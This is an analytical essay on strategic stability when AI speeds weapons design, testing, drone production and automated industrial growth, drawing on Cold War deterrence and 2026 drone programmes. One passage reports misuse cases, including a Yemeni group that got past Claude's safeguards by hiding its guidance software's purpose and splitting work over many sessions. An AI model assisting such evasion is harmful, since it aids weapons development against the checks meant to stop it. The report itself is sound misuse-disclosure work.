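# Strategic stability when AI lets states design and build weapons quickly

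## What is strategic stability, and why does the speed of arming matter to it?

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to start a war or to race to arm. American strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, and analysts still use it to judge new weapons, treaties and war plans. In those strategists' time, a major weapon took years to design, build and bring into service. Artificial intelligence (AI) may shorten that time by doing engineering work and running factories. Cold War theorists seldom had to consider the position of a state whose rival could multiply its forces within months.

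### Deterrence and second strikes

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act because the act would probably fail or would do them more harm than good. With nuclear weapons, the harm comes from retaliation, so the threat works only if enough of the defender's weapons would survive a surprise attack. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

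Robert McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that 400 warheads of about a megaton each could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 warheads, so a Soviet first strike would have had to destroy over four-fifths of them to leave fewer than 400 for retaliation.

This assurance depended on how the weapons were kept as well as how many there were. The United States kept its 1,000 Minuteman missiles in protected underground silos, most of its 41 missile submarines hidden at sea, and about 40 per cent of its 600 long-range bombers on high alert. The same missiles would have been easier to destroy if they had been parked in the open. What forces a state has, where it keeps them, how ready they are and how it plans to use them make up its force posture.

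A second-strike capability also limits what a rival can demand in peacetime. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in an 80,000 Hours interview that fear of nuclear retaliation has made it hard for any state to impose its political preferences on a nuclear-armed one. A state that lost the ability to retaliate could be coerced even if nobody attacked it.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

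Strategic stability has two parts. The first, crisis stability, means that neither side has a strong reason to strike first when war seems possible. The economist Thomas Schelling explained around 1960 that it can fail when striking first brings a real advantage, because each side may then attack merely out of fear that the other will. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage that the blog Isegoria (2026) reprints, he pointed to the armies of 1914, which depended on railways and reservists. Once a mobilisation was under way, it was hard and dangerous to stop, and neighbouring countries could not tell whether the country mobilising was only preparing for war or about to start one.

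Arms-race stability exists when neither state has a strong reason to build more or better weapons than its rival. It failed in 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had until then tolerated a limited force of long-range nuclear weapons, but early that year he learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan during the summer 1961 Berlin crisis. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton argues in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) that fear for the survival of Soviet forces helped bring about the decisions to send missiles to Cuba and to begin a major build-up of long-range forces.

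Acton prefers a narrower definition of strategic stability, covering only changes in posture caused by fear of an enemy's nuclear first strike. Fast arming needs the broader definition, because a state may also fear a mass of conventional missiles and drones, or fear that its rival will outbuild it. Under either definition, strategic stability explains only part of why wars happen. Critics such as David Yost have objected that states go to war over politics, whatever the properties of their missiles. Acton accepts this, but argues that once relations have broken down for some other reason, no state should feel pressure to strike first.

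He also treats crisis and arms-race instability as the same thing on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces can respond in several ways, and in the Cold War they took very different lengths of time:

| Response | Time needed | Cold War case |
|---|---|---|
| Use nuclear weapons first | Seconds to days | Soviet plans of the 1960s to pre-empt an American attack, which Moscow never carried out |
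| Raise the alert level | Hours or days | China in October 1969, fearing a Soviet attack |
| Move existing weapons | Months or years | Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 |
| Build more weapons or new types | Years | Soviet long-range build-up from 1962 |

Faster design and production would move the last of these responses up the table. A build-up that took weeks could begin after a crisis had started and finish before it ended. Leaders would then have far less time to work out what the new weapons were for, and would have to do so under the same pressure as when they interpret a raised alert.

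### Two reasons to attack, and one way to frighten a neighbour

A state makes a pre-emptive attack when it strikes first because it thinks its enemy is about to attack, for example by bombing the enemy's missiles as crews prepare to launch them. A state wages a preventive war when it starts a war now because it fears being weaker later, even if it expects no attack soon. Bombing a rival's half-finished missile factories would be preventive.

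The motives call for different remedies. Better-protected forces, reliable early warning and a working hotline all reduce the pressure to pre-empt. They do less for a state that worries about next year's balance of power, because a rival that will be stronger later cannot make a binding promise now not to use that strength. Theorists call this the commitment problem. If fast arming let a rival pull ahead within a month, a government might have to weigh the fear of decline and the fear of imminent attack at the same time.

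Both fears can arise even when neither state is an aggressor. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, on forces for the fiscal years 1968 to 1972, gives a clear example. He wrote that each side seemed to view the other's missiles as a potential first-strike threat, and that if the United States built a defence against ballistic missiles, Moscow would almost surely add offensive missiles to overcome it. He rejected the defence partly for that reason and partly because it would cost a great deal and protect little.

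### Stocks and flows

A state's stock of weapons is what it has on a given date, and the flow is what it can add in a month or a year. Schelling drew attention to the flow in 1976, when he asked whether India, which had tested a nuclear device two years earlier, "had the bomb". Schelling (2009) returned to the question in *A world without nuclear weapons?* and argued that a useful answer must be a schedule of how many weapons a government could mobilise and how soon. He remarked that Switzerland did not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two nuclear weapons, whereas India by 2009 might have needed a few weeks or less.

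He concluded from this that nuclear disarmament would create "a nervous world". With no stock of weapons, only the flow of new ones would matter. Every former nuclear power would keep plans to rebuild, and the first to finish could use its few weapons against everyone else's laboratories and stores. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit organisation, replied that governments would weigh the costs before rearming and that the urge to pre-empt need not be irresistible. That reply is reasonable for a disarmed world, because the great powers would have disarmed only after settling their quarrels, but states competing over AI have not settled theirs.

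Most Cold War analysis compared stocks of weapons. Modellers simulated an exchange between the two existing arsenals to see whether either side did better by striking first. Acton notes that missile accuracy and silo hardness were easy to quantify, which helps to explain why analysts focused on stocks. The other reason was that even an alarming rate of arming was small compared with the existing arsenals. In a worst case in McNamara's memorandum, the Soviet Union would have fitted several accurate warheads to each of its heaviest missiles, converting 50 missiles by fiscal 1971 and 50 more in each of the next two years, against an American force of about 1,050 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines.

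Planners did take the rate of arming into account. McNamara expected the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles to grow from 310–364 launchers in 1966 to 660–1,000 in 1971, and he had already raised his projection for 1968 from 514–582 to 600–700 because of a faster rate of deployment. But an error of roughly a hundred launchers, found two years ahead, did not endanger the American ability to retaliate.

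### Time to notice, to respond and to negotiate

Three assumptions made this tolerable, and a large, fast flow would weaken all of them.

During the Cold War, rivals could see major weapons coming. Washington could watch Soviet crews building missile silos, and McNamara estimated that it would detect some new missile technologies about three years before the Soviet Union deployed them in significant numbers. In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that science's dependence on people made such projects easier to detect. Large projects needed many scientists, a lot of money and a long time, which left traces that outsiders could find. Research inside a data centre may leave fewer traces. Governments have misjudged each other even without this added difficulty. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the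 Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and, more recently, the surprise over cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

States also had time to respond, though less than the three years of warning might suggest. If the Navy had switched parts with long production times to missile submarines in fiscal 1967, ten extra submarines would have arrived in 1971 and 1972. Fifty missiles of an advanced new type could have been ready by the end of fiscal 1973. A response could take longer than the warning allowed, but the large existing force provided protection in the meantime. McNamara felt he could leave these options unused because he judged that the planned American force could retaliate adequately even against the extreme threats.

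A simple calculation shows how quickly that cushion could disappear. If a rival's force doubles every *D* years and a defender needs *L* years to put a response into service, the rival's force grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) in the meantime. With a doubling time of five years, roughly the lower end of the forecast for Soviet missiles, and a delay of four years, the factor is about 1.7. If the doubling time falls to six months, the factor is 256. Shortages of materials and machines would stop real growth long before that, and a defender with equally good AI could build its response sooner. Cutting the delay to one year, with the same six-month doubling time, would reduce the factor to 4. But faster factories would not shorten the part of the delay that governments spend noticing, arguing and deciding.

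Long-lived weapons raise a related problem, because a navy cannot redesign a submarine fleet as quickly as AI might improve undersea sensing. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

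Negotiation was even slower. McNamara proposed talks on limiting nuclear arms in September 1967. The Soviet government agreed to them the following year, and the 1968 broadcast *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* gave him credit for it. The treaties came in 1972. The preamble of the treaty on missile defences, quoted in Russia in Global Affairs, links limits on defences to a slower race in offensive arms and a lower risk of nuclear war. Such agreements depend on weapons counts that are still roughly accurate when the treaty is signed. If one side could double its force during the talks, the two sides would have to negotiate over factories as well as missiles.

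### From faster arming to reasons for war

Much of the writing on AI and strategic stability is about AI that speeds up decisions or takes part in nuclear command. Those risks could arise even between two arsenals that never changed in size. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, surveys work on shrinking decision time and on nuclear threats backed by automated systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers whether weaker states might hand launch decisions to AI, with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) deals mainly with early warning, surveillance and war at machine speed. Fast arming is a different danger, because it could arise even if people made every launch decision slowly and well.

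It depends on a chain of four claims:

1. AI greatly raises design and production capacity, a state's ability to develop weapons, make them in quantity and put them into service.
2. States use that capacity to change their forces quickly.
3. Leaders then revise what they expect the balance of power to be in a year or two.
4. Those expectations give one side or the other new reasons to strike or to race.

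Each claim can fail even if the ones before it hold. In *The Platform*, Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the prospects of AI, argues broadly that capacity will rise, as he expects AI to help people at every stage from design through production to deployment and adaptation. A state that gains this capacity still has much to do before its forces change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the United States would need substitutes for Chinese components to make autonomous drones in bulk, and that those substitutes do not yet exist. Using the drones to full effect would mean redesigning doctrine, force structure, training and supply. Without these changes, a large stock of drones does little to reduce a rival's security, although the rival may not know that the changes are missing.

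Leaders act on forecasts, so their expectations can shift before any weapon is built, and can shift because of evidence that turns out to be wrong. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for verifying how states use AI chips, warns that a self-reinforcing lead could push rivals into military action to stop it. Pruet and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how abruptly the advantage arrives. A state can wait if it believes it has time to adapt, but if it expects a rival's small lead to become decisive soon, it may see waiting as worse than war.

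## How could AI shorten the path from a weapon's design to a fielded force?

The faster a state can turn a lead in AI into weapons in service, the less time its rivals have to adapt. Fielding a weapon takes seven stages. A government sets the requirement (what the weapon has to do), and engineers then design the weapon and test it. The manufacturer prepares machines, a production line and suppliers (tooling) and starts production. Military units then train with the weapon and develop a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with it. AI helps most with the early stages, which consist largely of documents, calculations and code. It has done much less for stages that need physical parts or a change in how an army works.

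### A ten-year programme

Suppose a weapon takes ten years: four of design, three of testing, and three of tooling and production. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls by just over a third, to 0.4 + 3 + 3 = 6.4 years. If tooling and production also become ten times faster, the total falls to 0.4 + 3 + 0.3 = 3.7 years. Testing then takes up 81 per cent of the time, and even instant design and production would save only another 0.7 years. The part of a job that does not speed up limits the gain for the whole, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

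Halving the testing time as well would cut the total to 2.2 years. These totals are for stages completed one after another, but a state in a hurry might order its machine tools before testing ends. That would save time but risk building thousands of weapons that do not work. The totals also cover only the time up to delivery. If units needed two more years to learn to use the weapon, the 3.7 years would become 5.7.

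The example gives the wait for the first batch, but a production line that runs ten times faster can also make ten times as many weapons in the same period. New software for weapons already in service needs no tooling or production, so almost all the time saved in design also comes off the time needed to field it. A rival using satellites to count launchers and hangars would see no change.

### Requirements and design

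Some of the best public evidence on AI in weapons engineering comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, because it looks for customers who break its rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

One of the Chinese cases concerned the requirement stage. An operator whom Anthropic links to a defence manufacturer used Claude to draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. The operator had Claude review each draft as a hostile expert, then used the criticism in the next version. Anthropic concluded that this sped up both the paperwork and the review. The Chinese navy would still have to decide whether it wanted the system, and armed forces can take a long time over much smaller decisions.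 Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that the US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the current one in June 2025.

The Yemeni case was about design. A group in the north of the country had three rocket and missile programmes and used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding the software's purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. It then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had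 fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude.

In *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers to "expect more of this", arguing that AI spreads expertise. That seems right for small groups, although the Yemeni group already had hardware and knew how to work with it, so AI made up only for a shortage of programmers. A great power already has plenty of programmers, so it would gain mainly in speed. The Yemeni case does not measure gains in speed, because Anthropic does not estimate how long the software would have taken without Claude.

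A Russian case gives a rough idea of the pace. A small freelance team started work on drone-swarm software in mid-May 2026 and had loaded code onto physical circuit boards by the time Anthropic cut off its access, in August at the latest. State programmes are harder to observe. A defence researcher in China took a set of programs for planning attacks on air defences through 12 versions with Claude's help, but also ran a separate AI model on an internal network, where an American company cannot monitor the work.

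Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested five models on writing flight software for a simulated drone. The models saw the result of each flight and revised their code. In the main test, the best model succeeded on 80 per cent of launches at the easiest setting but on only 20 per cent of 540 launches across all nine settings. The weakest succeeded on 0.7 per cent overall, and no model was reliable at the hardest settings. Because models available at the same time differed so widely, the 20 per cent figure may soon be out of date. Anthropic adds that nothing replaces testing in hardware and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint.

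### Testing

Designing a weapon faster can do little to get it fielded sooner. Steckler recounts that the US Navy signed a contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and had one flying a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Instant design would have saved about one of those seven years, though it might have saved somewhat more because engineers kept developing the aircraft during testing. The missile defence system THAAD took even longer, from a contract in 1992 to first fielding in 2008. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and weak quality control had caused its early test failures.

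AI can run simulations before a test and help explain a failure afterwards, as it did for the Yemeni group. It cannot yet replace a test flight, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate.

States can still cut testing time sharply by accepting more failures. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It now takes as little as two weeks, which is roughly 25 to 50 times faster and a larger gain than any in the ten-year example. Steckler attributes the change to a war for national survival and to drones so cheap that units can throw away a bad model. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told him. No government could treat a missile submarine or an early-warning system that way, so the weapons that matter most to nuclear deterrence are among those whose testing is hardest to shorten.

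The United States has also reduced testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its weapons-testing office and 80 per cent to its budget. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, and the Pentagon has far too little capacity to evaluate generative AI independently. Weapons may reach units sooner as a result, but with more undiscovered faults. The American Switchblade, a small flying munition, did poorly in Ukraine because its early testing had not prepared it for heavy Russian jamming.

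### Tooling and production

Ukraine and Russia each make millions of drones a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Sceptics had doubted his original pledge of 1 million.

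Procurement figures show similarly fast growth. By October 2026, the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency had 5.5 times as many drones on order as in the same months of 2025, and almost 3.7 times as many had been delivered, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). (Despite the headline, this is a rise of about 270 per cent.) At that rate, deliveries double roughly every six months. Real arms production has therefore already grown this fast, though only in one agency's purchases of a cheap weapon.

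Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up over 80 per cent of the global commercial market and 90 per cent of the American one. Chinese factories also supply cheap parts to both sides of the war in Ukraine. A country with that industry could presumably make large numbers of small military drones without much new tooling.

The United States has had more trouble. The Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. To avoid creating a new bureaucracy, the initiative used the armed services' existing funds, and the services then insisted on using their existing contracts. Most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

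The Pentagon started a second effort, the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, in late 2025. Manufacturers compete in a series of trials called Gauntlets, and the winners receive orders. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) described the original goal and the delivery schedule. Later progress appears in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) and in Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

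| Programme | Target | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Several thousand systems by August 2025 | Hundreds delivered | Steckler |
| Drone Dominance, first round | 30,000 drones within five months of March 2026 | 22,320 on order and 13,440 delivered by 25 August | DefenseScoop; Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Drone Dominance, second round | About 60,000 drones | Winners announced in September 2026 | Harper |
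| Drone Dominance, whole programme | First more than 300,000 by 2027, later more than 200,000 | Two of four main rounds held by September 2026 | DefenseScoop; Harper |

The Pentagon says it has ordered 30,000 drones, about 7,700 more than were listed on the programme's own tracker in August. Deliveries were late but speeding up. According to the tracker, companies had shipped 2,960 drones by June, and the Pentagon had accepted 1,040 (Breaking Defense, 2026). By late August deliveries had risen more than fourfold, although only three of the eleven companies had finished their orders.

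Inside Unmanned Systems attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using cheap Chinese components, and other suppliers do not make enough motors, batteries, chips, sensors or navigation units. The programme's officials knew this in advance and hoped that large orders would persuade American firms to invest. A federal office has lent one drone company $800 million to make components, and the Army is setting up its own production. Design software will not end the shortage, but this investment in production may ease it within a few years.

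By contrast, Skycutter, the British company that won the first round, says in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) that its Ukrainian partner makes 123,000 drones a month. At that rate, the partner could fill the first-round order in under six days, but not with the parts that American law requires.

Cost is a further obstacle, but estimates vary widely. One manufacturer whom Steckler quotes says the ban on Chinese parts makes drone-building in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". The Pentagon's prices imply a much smaller gap. It began with a target of $5,000 per drone and hopes to reach about $3,000. Wages explain some of the gap. A Ukrainian equipment manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of the American wage.

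Some shortages lie further up the supply chain. The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and China is on course to control the market for the simpler chips that drones use in large numbers. Warheads need explosives, which come from chemical plants, so building ten times as many airframes would not by itself produce ten times as many armed drones. The AI boom adds to the shortages too, as a company building unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes with data-centre builders for Caterpillar engines.

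AI can help with the office work of production. In one of the Russian cases Anthropic reported, a procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and prepare tenders of about 40 items each. This saves clerks time, but factories still have to make components such as motors.

Totals can also mislead about what kind of force a state is building. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, at a cost of about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of these were defences against drones. Only about 1,300 were long-range one-way attack drones, the closest of the systems to a cheap missile. A rival that planned around the total would greatly overestimate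 the threat.

### Delivery, training and doctrine

After drones leave the factory, they still have to be inspected before they can join a force. In the August count, one of the three companies that had completed their orders had delivered 2,000 drones, all of which were still awaiting inspection.

Units then need people who can use the weapons. Soldiers in Ukraine told Steckler that an FPV drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The US Army's new course lasts three weeks, though operators of its larger drones train for at least a year. AI may help by making the weapons easier to use. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Even so, Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone operators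 in 2025 and is recruiting more.

Doctrine can take longer than anything else. From 2014, the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The drones could not launch as quickly as the helicopters or fly in the same weather, and some units left them behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the arrangement until 2025. For about a decade, anyone counting the Army's equipment would have credited it with a capability that its pilots avoided using. Replicator repeated part of the mistake by sending units new systems without guidance on how to fight with them. War does not remove the delay either. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine then needed several more months to fly them consistently, even though its pilots had begun training soon after the decision.

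AI has moved fastest where it fitted into an existing organisation. An American official told a journalist that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, target processing probably no longer limited the campaign. Steckler doubts that the extra speed achieved much, because the bombing has produced few favourable results.

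Human approval also takes time. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Commanders can loosen approval rules quickly, which makes this one of the easier and riskier delays to remove.

### How much of the growth comes from AI?

AI seems to account for very little of the growth in drone output. In Ukraine, contracts grew faster than deliveries, which suggests that money and wartime demand drove production. Most of the drones depend on human pilots, cheap labour and Chinese parts. The American programme also began with funding. In the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes a billion-dollar fund and a promise of steady orders that would persuade private investors to pay for factories.

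Simple designs account for much of the rest. The United States' fastest recent success is LUCAS, a long-range one-way attack drone. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025. Central Command announced the first squadron's deployment to the Middle East on 3 December, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The drone had been used in combat by the end of February 2026, according to Simkins's *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). SpektreWorks had reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed-136, so Iranian engineers had already done much of the design work, and years of use had shown that the idea worked. Copying shortened what were the first two stages in the ten-year example, without any help from AI.

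The improvement between Gauntlets is harder to explain. In the first, only 24 per cent of the drones managed to fly 10 kilometres. In the second, about six months later, all 11 models that the testers flew at long range reached 15 kilometres. AI coding tools may have helped the engineers, but competition may have helped too, as may criticism from the soldiers who flew the drones. Pentagon testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) emphasises the companies' link with the soldiers' units, which lets the companies revise their designs every week or month instead of over years.

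The drone boom therefore doesn't prove that AI has already made rapid arming possible, though the bottlenecks of 2026 may not last. Steckler studied mainly one country, which was not fighting for survival, and he expects that a total war against an equally powerful enemy would lower most of the barriers he lists. Industrial and technical problems would take longer to solve, but an automated industry able to expand itself would fundamentally change how quickly a state could arm.

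For now, AI is likely to speed up arming most in states that already have the factories and parts but mainly lack designs. For small drones, that describes China much better than the United States. Two rivals with equally good AI could therefore arm at very different speeds.

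## How fast could armed forces grow if factories were automated?

A drone factory adds to a force at a steady rate, but that rate can rise if other factories make robots and machine tools for new factories. Today a shortage of workers soon limits this kind of growth. If AI could control robots well enough to replace those workers, a country could put most of its output into new capacity and keep doubling it until energy, materials or land ran short. Most estimates of the doubling time, at least for the first few doublings, lie between several months and about four years. A rival could probably keep up if doubling took about four years, but if it took only several months, a rival that hesitated for a few months could fall far behind.

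### Gubrud's argument

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) was an early attempt to work out how such growth would affect a military rivalry. Gubrud focused mainly on molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology in which tiny machines assemble products, including copies of themselves, from simple raw materials. He thought the machines might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes and complete a whole military build-up in a day. Because their number would double with each generation, a state that fell one generation behind would have roughly half its rival's forces. A lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. Two roughly equal powers would each want to start building first, and the race would slow only when matter and energy ran short. Gubrud drew the same conclusion about any military production fully automated by advanced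 AI.

Nobody has built a molecular factory, and Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complains that almost nobody is estimating how long even very capable AI would need to develop particular future technologies. But Gubrud's argument requires only that a generation be short compared with the time a government takes to react, not that it last fifteen minutes.

His prediction that states would use the capacity once they had it was less well supported. He thought a large gap between what a state could cheaply build and what it did build was very unlikely to last. Yet he also observed that the superpowers could probably have made several times as many nuclear weapons without intolerable strain, and had no reason to. They already had more than enough to retaliate. States may find it harder to decide when they have enough conventional weapons, because their value depends much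 more on how many the other side has.

### What a head start is worth

If two states expand production with the same doubling time *T* and one starts later by *d*, the leader's advantage is 2^(*d*/*T*), the same formula used earlier for a slow response. A six-month delay gives the leader an advantage of 1.4 to 1 if *T* is a year, 4 to 1 if it is three months and 64 to 1 if it is one month.

Existing weapons reduce the effect. A state making 500 weapons a month needs 20 months to match a force of 10,000 if its output stays constant, and about 10 months if its output doubles every six months. The table below adds existing stocks to the two-state example. Each state begins with 10,000 weapons and makes 500 a month. The leader's output then starts doubling every three months, and the other state's does the same six months later.

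| Months since the leader began | Leader's force | Late starter's force | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 16,500 | 13,000 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 42,500 | 19,500 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 146,300 | 45,500 | 3.2 |

By month six, the leader is producing four times as much as its rival, but its force is only 1.3 times as large. A rival that watches factories therefore gets a much earlier warning than one that counts weapons.

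Growth in output must also stop eventually. If both states hit the same ceiling, the late starter reaches it six months after the leader, however short the doubling time. Very fast growth would give the leader an enormous but brief advantage in production, and the leader would know that the advantage was about to shrink.

### Three estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides automated growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-off gain in physical output of about tenfold, combining a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. The third stage is nanotechnology of the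 kind Gubrud described.

The authors estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. American manufacturers in 2022 used about $2 of plant and equipment for every $1 of value they added. If all that value went into more plant and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. The authors shorten this to a year or less, a guess based mainly on their view that AI could run the factories two to four times as productively.

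Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months, but the cost of building new factories quickly lengthens this to between one and two years. Replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI labour then shortens it to about one year. The authors seem unsure how far to trust these figures, as they favour about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

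They also expect growth to speed up, because goods get cheaper to make as firms make more of them. On their figures, the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it took three doublings, starting at one a year, the first three would take three years, the next three eighteen months and the next three nine months, for a 512-fold increase in just over five years. The authors think doubling could eventually take days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, though these animals do not have to make steel or computer chips.

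*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that AI can match or exceed people at most cognitive work, which it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and can also run robots. Its calculation uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and figures for the equipment each industry holds.

A single-industry version, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose that for every $1 of yearly output an industry uses up 50 cents of materials and spends 10 cents replacing worn-out equipment. That leaves 40 cents. If producing another $1 a year takes 80 cents of new equipment, the industry can grow by 50 per cent a year, which means doubling in about 17 months. With many industries, the condition is

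*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* is the list of industries' outputs, *A* the inputs they use up, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment, *B* the equipment they need per unit of output, and *g* the growth rate. Binder looks for the mix of industries that gives the highest *g*.

The doubling time would be roughly a year. In Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, it is 1.2 years at current factory hours and just under 11 months if factories run around the clock. Allowing for costlier mining and energy and for construction delays raises the around-the-clock figure to 1.2 years. According to the article, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. This seems inconsistent with the series, where such a rise lengthens the doubling time at current hours from 1.2 years to 2.1.

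No existing economy has the mix of industries that grows fastest. The United States makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover, using energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. Energy production first doubles in 4.3 years at current working hours, or 2.4 years with work around the clock, and the next doubling takes less than two years either way. With realistic construction delays and some growth in consumption, the first doubling usually takes four or five years. The third part lets producers change their methods, for example by doing without offices or using cheaper machines that wear out sooner. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months once the economy has the right mix.

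Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) addresses the more immediate question of how fast output could grow while people still run the factories. It mostly leaves out robots that build robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, with output doubling every 33 months, and 16,000 humanoid robots, with output doubling every six months. In the most comparable past surges in demand, drawn from cases ranging from wartime tanks to shells for Ukraine, the annual growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Applied to drones, that implies a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

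| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots and other machines | About a year at first, eventually days or weeks | AI and robots |
| Binder, ideal mix of industries | All physical output | About a year | AI and robots, using 2017 methods |
| Binder, starting from today's economy | Energy production | Usually four or five years, then faster | AI and robots, using 2017 methods |
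| Binder, improved methods | All physical output | Four to eight months | AI and robots |
| Denain and Rivière, after a surge in demand | Yearly drone output | 10 to 16 months | People, with existing machines |

The agreement between the first two rows is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both calculations compare American output with the American stock of equipment, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder, among others, for suggesting their first method. The calculations also don't show that anyone will automate all this work. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on an online forum made this criticism, writing that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

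Denain and Rivière stay closest to observed production, but they may be too cautious about cheap weapons. In their data, the war in Ukraine raised the growth of first-person-view drone production only from 11 to 32 per cent a year. Deliveries to Ukraine's procurement agency have recently grown far faster, though one agency's purchases can grow much faster than world output.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

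If every country grows at the same steady rate, a country that starts ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. For its lead over all the others to keep widening, growth has to speed up as economies get larger. Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) uses a model in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so a country twice as large as its rival grows twice as fast, and its share of world output climbs towards 100 per cent.

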